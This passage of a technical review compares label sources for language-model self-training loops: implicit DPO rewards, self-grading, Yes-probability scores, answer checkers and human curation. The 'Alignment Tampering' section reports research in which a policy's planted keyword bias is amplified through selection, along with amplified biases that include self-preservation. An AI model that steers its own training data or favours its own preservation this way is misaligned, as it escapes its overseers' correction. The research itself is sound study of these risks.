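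In the main test, each agent attempted every task eight times, and one attempt was selected using a score. The table shows average success rates on four benchmarks covering tool use, shopping and customer service.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Best score based on the agent's own confidence | 31.4 | 55.8 |
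| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came mainly from the shopping and airline tasks. On AgentDojo, a single attempt that always took the most probable token did better than the progress advantage for both models. The researchers also chose the rule for combining token scores task by task, which favours their method, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the baselines.

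They also used the scores to predict whether a run would succeed. The AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 for four agents on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks it was 0.66 to 0.72, well below the 0.85 to 0.90 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached as a judge for three of those agents.

A smaller experiment tested how much using the wrong reference worsens the choice among attempts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference, and used each reference to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where each move has a certain result, using the true reference led to a successful attempt every time. Using the base model instead improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, all the references gave similar gains and stayed far from a perfect choice, as expected if luck decided many attempts.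 Whoever runs a self-labelling loop can avoid using the wrong reference by saving the exact one from every round.

### Putting the token scores into the training loss

The tokens a policy writes tend to have positive log-ratios, the same tendency that favours long responses. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, subtract the average, which is beta times the KL divergence at that position, so that a typical token scores zero. They then train the policy so that the total matches how well a response did relative to others for the same prompt:

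$$\frac12\left[\sum_t\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big)-\big(R-\bar R\big)\right]^2$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar R$ is the average over the group, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at token $t$, which the loss treats as a constant. If two of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the rest. A second loss uses the centred token scores as advantages in a PPO update. Only the first loss uses the correctness labels, so the policy's own scores determine how the second one distributes credit.

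The main experiment uses a beta of 0.0005, so a response would need a net log-ratio of 1,500 to reach a target of 0.75. The first loss is therefore unlikely to fit its targets closely. As long as the log-ratios are small, its gradient is almost the same as an ordinary policy gradient with the group average as the baseline, so any large difference from GRPO probably comes from the second loss. In an ablation, training was slower with the first loss alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

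On Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the correctness labels, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers tuned VIMPO's two extra settings, so the two-point lead with clean labels is weak evidence that VIMPO is better.

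*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) uses token scores within DPO itself. Ordinary DPO adds up the token rewards with equal weight, but Se-DPO first multiplies each one by a weight that a small network computes from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. A large reward suggests that the token matters, while high uncertainty suggests that its reward is noisy. The weights average one within each response. They change throughout training because the important tokens change. In one run, only about a third of the tokens with the highest weights early on were still among the highest at the end.

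When outside reward models labelled the pairs, Se-DPO raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% with one labeller and from 41.7% to 47.2% with the other. Responses also grew longer, though Zhao and colleagues report that a large lead remained after adjusting for length. But scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers out of ten, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 and from 8.0 to 7.4 respectively, both below the model's 7.9 before this training. The researchers do not explain why the two benchmarks disagree. One possible cause is that the weights reinforce whatever the policy has already learned to favour, since a token with a large implicit reward gets more influence whether or not that reward is right.

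## Choosing where the labels come from

The implicit reward is one of several ways to label a policy's responses. A self-training loop can also ask the policy for a grade, use a separate model, check answers with a program, or pay people to label them. Automatic checks avoid the cost of human labels and the bias of AI labels. However, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that these checks give sparse rewards and suit only some tasks. The table compares all these sources, including two ways of asking the policy to judge its own responses.

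| Source | Cost of a label | What the label contains | Independent of the policy? | Needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | One pass through two models | A continuous score, one term per token | No | A DPO run and its exact reference model |
| Prompted grade | One or more written verdicts | Usually a whole number up to 5 | No | A model that can follow a grading prompt, usually with judging examples |
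| Probability of "Yes" | One pass through one model | A continuous score per response | No | An instruction-tuned model and a tested prompt for each type of task |
| Outside reward model | One pass through another model | A continuous score per response | Partly, depending on its training data | Preference data and a separate training run |
| Answer checker | Running a program | Right or wrong | Yes | Reference answers or tests |
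| People | Often $1 to $10, and weeks of waiting | Usually which of two responses is better | Yes, but they see only the responses on offer | Instructions and trained annotators |

Independent labels aren't always better than labels from the implicit reward. An outside reward model beat the implicit reward in Lin and colleagues' loop, and it beat CREAM by a wide margin on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.

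### Asking the model to grade itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the loop in which a model grades its own responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, a model wrote verdicts on responses that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the verdicts whose scores matched the human order. Each round then works as follows:

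1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times, and the scores are averaged. The grading prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The best and worst responses form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
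5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with a beta of 0.1.

The paper counts the supervised fine-tuning as the first of its three rounds, so only two rounds used self-assigned labels.

| Measure | Round 1 (supervised) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, not adjusted for length | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average response length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
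| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench score for maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench score for other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. A blind evaluation on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, although the researchers did the rating themselves.

The model also became a slightly better judge without any new judging examples, but the three-point gain is not far above sampling error for a test set of 541 examples. The original judging examples raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the measured skill came from human rankings. Zhou and colleagues likewise added 2,000 judging examples before starting their loop.

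The wording of the grading prompt strongly affects how often the model agrees with people. With a different five-point prompt, and before it had been given any judging examples, the model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs. This is far below 50%, probably because the model often gave both responses the same score.

Yuan and colleagues ran one model for three rounds and did no safety evaluation. They used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training within each round, so the loop had some outside guidance. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, prompted grading failed in the third round much as DICE did, with Llama 3's score falling from 21.80% to 16.86%.

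### Training the judge as well

Applying DPO to a model's responses improves its judging only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore also trains the model to judge, using the model's evaluations of its own judgments.

For each of 5,000 prompts per round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses and graded each one 11 times, producing 385,000 written verdicts per round. For each prompt, the model then took the response whose scores varied most and compared its verdicts two at a time, in both orders, which can take another 110 comparisons. The best and worst verdicts became a preference pair for judging, and DPO trained the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses.

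To control length, they treated responses with nearly the top score as equally good and chose the shortest. Among those scoring near the bottom, they rejected the longest. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout.

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading with the same length control | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
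| Self-grading with judge training | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

The two methods performed almost equally after round 3, and most of the final gap appeared in round 4. Judge training had stopped after round 2, so if it caused the gap, its benefit was delayed.

Direct tests of the judge are less encouraging. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for the model without judge training. The standard error of each figure is almost four points. When each model chose the best and worst of its own responses, both agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time.

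Training also made the model worse at comparing verdicts. The extra layer of self-judgement had introduced a bias toward higher scores, and training amplified it. The model preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

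Wu and colleagues also tried an outside reward model with 34 billion parameters. After one round of training on its labels, the win rate was 24.63%, slightly below the starting point. They suspect the reward model favoured long responses.

### Coarse grades and the probability of "Yes"

On a five-point scale, many responses get the same grade. Averaging several grades for each response breaks some ties but takes longer. The model's token probabilities contain finer information that is lost in a written grade.

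Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ask the model whether a response is suitable and read the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42 and "No" 0.21, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.21), or 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a version with a wrong base case scored 0.35. Because the score is not a log-ratio, it needs neither a reference model nor earlier preference training. The method is called Implicit Preference Optimization and is unrelated to identity preference optimization, which has the same initials.

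The table compares the method with five-point grading by the same models on RewardBench.

| Model | Probability of "Yes" | Five-point grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% | 49.8% |

These figures exaggerate the difference in judgement because a tie counts as a mistake. For example, if Mistral had tied on 80% of pairs, a score of 17% would mean that it ranked 85% of the remaining pairs correctly. Yuan and colleagues' loop discards ties, so ties would reduce the amount of training data without adding wrong labels.

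The score still depends on the prompt given to the judging model. With prompts meant for other types of task, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Models specialized in mathematics were also worse judges than general ones, perhaps because their training favours long reasoning over one-word answers.

Garg and colleagues then ran one round of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four responses to each of 4,000 prompts.

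| Source of labels | AlpacaEval | IFEval (following precise instructions) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0 | 40.1 | 50.8 |
| Five-point grade | 69.6 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| Outside reward model | 77.4 | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 78.2 | 39.2 | 54.4 |

The paper gives 53.5 as the average before training, but its five scores average 50.8. Measured from 50.8, training on the "Yes" probabilities raised the average by 3.6 points. This method's lead over the outside reward model is small for a single run with 500 questions per benchmark, and the outside model did better on a 1B Llama. The experiment didn't include DPO's implicit reward, so it doesn't show which internal score is better for a model that already has an implicit reward.

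### Checking answers where answers exist

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, self-grading improved performance least on mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of such methods and has the model judge each reasoning step instead of the whole response. When the correct answer is known, a program can supply the label.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. They paired a random solution that reached the right answer with a random one that didn't, and trained on these pairs for one round. They also tried reward models trained on annotations from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

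| Source of labels | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer checker | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Reward model for whole solutions | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Reward model for steps | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Step rewards combined with answer checks | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

Checking answers worked about as well as the reward models and needed no extra training. But even correct labels barely helped Llama, so a failed self-training loop doesn't always mean its labels were bad.

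Much of the gain looks like sharpening, where the model more reliably solves problems it could already solve in some attempts. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 64.2% to 74.2% after training with the answer checker, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts hardly changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. On Minerva-Math, a harder set, that share rose from 35.3% to 41.2%.

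Six rounds of DPO with answer checks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 32.0% to 48.2% on five harder benchmarks. Two reinforcement learning methods trained on the same 8,000 problems reached 46.9% and 47.7%. The three results are effectively equal, because one benchmark has only 30 problems and a single extra correct answer there moves the average by 0.7 points. DPO took about a day on four GPUs, while one of the reinforcement learning runs took a day and a half on 32. DPO's progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, and Tu and colleagues got further gains by sampling more varied solutions.

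A checker produces a pair only when some solutions to a problem are right and others are wrong, so the hardest problems contribute few pairs. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of yielding a pair. The chance falls to 34% for a problem it solves 5% of the time, and to 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

Correct answers can also come from faulty reasoning, and a correctness label doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear. Essays, advice and tone usually have no reference answer to check against. An implicit reward or a prompted judge can provide labels in these cases, but it brings back the problem of bias.

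### When the policy shapes the choices

An outside labeller can choose only among the responses it receives. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses recommend a particular brand, and these are better written than the rest. A perfect judge of quality who picks the best of 16 responses will choose a brand recommendation on 56% of prompts, because at least one appears that often. If the recommendations were unrelated to quality, they would make up 5% of the chosen responses.

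Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested this effect in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). Despite the paper's title, the effect doesn't require the model to intend to influence its training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a preference pair.

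The keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 41.2% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the keyword itself.

The table shows how often the keyword appeared before and after optimization. "Best of 16" means that a reward model selected one of 16 responses, with no further training of the policy.

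| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO on the altered model | 19.4% | about 100% |
| Best of 16 from the altered model | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with the link to quality present on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, with a weaker link to quality | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO on an unaltered Qwen3-4B, using a reward model trained on the biased pairs | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an unaltered Llama-3.2-3B, using the same method | 11.0% | 15.0% |

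When the keyword had almost no link to quality, selection did not make it more common. The researchers also found that nine other biases were amplified, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation.

DPO also biased the implicit reward toward the keyword. In pairs with similar content, the response with the keyword had the higher reward 74.4% of the time. If this model labelled its own responses in the next round, it would favour those with the keyword even when quality was equal. Hahm and colleagues did not run such a self-training loop.

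Replacing the labeller did not stop the keyword from becoming more common. In matched pairs, four outside reward models gave higher scores to the responses without the keyword. But selecting from the policy's responses with these models still favoured the keyword, because the better ones contained it. Passing a direct test for bias therefore does not guarantee that a labeller will produce unbiased training data.

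Collecting new comparisons each round substantially suppressed the bias only in the fifth round, after it had grown quickly in the first three. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. By then, most new pairs had the keyword in both responses, so they contained no evidence for or against it. Two reward models designed to resist misleading features limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of responses, but the policies' win rates reached only 64% and 70%. A third design allowed win rates above 90%, but the keyword appeared in almost every response.

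One proposed method looks for responses that form two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards. It identified prompts containing the trigger phrase with an AUROC of 0.74, but its false positive rate of 56% makes it impractical as an alarm.

The main limit of the study is that the researchers created the link between keyword and quality on purpose. Whether similar links arise in ordinary training remains an open question. But mixing only 5% of such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset was enough for selection to amplify the keyword.

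### Human choices over repeated rounds

In a self-consuming loop, a model trains on outputs from earlier versions of itself. If people choose which outputs to keep and their preferences stay fixed, earlier theory predicts that a single model will gradually move toward what they prefer. This can fail if people's preferences change or if several models train on one another's outputs.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. With $p_t$ as the model's output distribution and $w_t$ as the users' preferences, each round applies

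$$p_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{data}}+\eta\,p_t^{\text{chosen}},\qquad w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+b\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Here $p_t^{\text{chosen}}$ is the distribution of outputs that users select, $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed dataset, $\eta$ is the share of synthetic training data, $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the new outputs' features, and $b$ is the speed of the drift.

Suppose a model writes formally 60% of the time and casually 40%, and users initially like both styles equally. Suppose also that the styles are unrelated features, that $b=0.5$, and that users choose from many candidates, with the odds of choosing a style proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. If all training data is synthetic, 99% of responses are formal after ten rounds. If the model had started at 40% formal, the casual style would have become dominant. If half the data comes from a fixed set split evenly between the styles,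 the formal share ends up at about 50%.

Wei and colleagues prove that both patterns occur more generally. A large enough initial advantage becomes permanent without fixed data, but the loop reaches the same outcome from any start if there is enough fixed data. The bound for the second result is very conservative, and in this example it covers only mixtures with less than 1% synthetic data. The researchers experimented with small image models and GPT-2, and they assumed the drift in preferences instead of measuring it in people.

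*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. In the main image experiment, each model's data was half real and half curated synthetic. Colour scores stood in for the choices of human users, who preferred warm images from one model and cool images from the other. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more curated images per round. Its score improved when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but fell in a setting where that share was larger and so more of the added images had been selected for the opposite preference.

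The conflict was built into the experiment, which involved no people. It is still a reason to find out how another team selected its data before mixing that data into a self-training loop, since labels that reflect human choices may reflect a different group's goals.

### A procedure for choosing

The type of task narrows the options:

| Task | Source to try first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
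| Mathematics, or code with good tests | Answer checker | Faulty reasoning, poor explanations and gaps in the tests |
| General requests similar to the original preference data | Implicit reward with a length penalty | Biases learned from that data |
| The same kinds of request, but no preference-trained model | Probability of "Yes" | Errors caused by the wording of the question |
| A new subject, language or style | Outside reward model or strong AI judge | Differences between its training data and the new task |
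| Advice or refusals where mistakes could cause serious harm | People with relevant expertise | Faults shared by every response they see |

Before the first round, people should label about 400 pairs of the current policy's responses to a random sample of the intended prompts. Every candidate labeller should rank the same pairs. At 70% accuracy against the human labels, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points, so when labellers differ by less than that, cost can decide between them. If no labeller does clearly better than chance on some type of prompt, that type should be left out of self-training until better labels are available.

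Some material must never be used for training or choosing settings, including a set of prompts, the human labels on responses to them, and one judge from a different model family than the labeller. Annotators should provide some of these labels before they have read much of the model's output, in case their preferences drift. The loop can, however, mix the original preference pairs into training, as DICE does.

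Comparing the chosen responses with all the sampled responses in each round can show which features the loop is about to amplify. If 5% of samples mention a brand but 30% of chosen ones do, the loop is about to amplify brand mentions, whoever supplied the labels. To test whether people prefer the feature, some responses can be edited so that only this feature changes, and people can compare the versions. If they don't prefer it, the training data can include edited pairs in which both versions are equally good but only one has the feature, and that version is chosen in half the pairs. These pairs give the model evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

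Human labels must return in any of these cases:

- The loop moves to a new kind of prompt.
- The labeller's accuracy on fresh samples falls by more than sampling error.
- The held-out judge stops preferring the new model, or disagrees with the loop's labels more often than before.
- A feature that nobody asked for keeps becoming more common.

People should label new responses from the current policy. If all the sampled responses share a fault, more comparisons between them won't remove it. The annotators then need to write better responses or compare the policy's responses with ones from another source.
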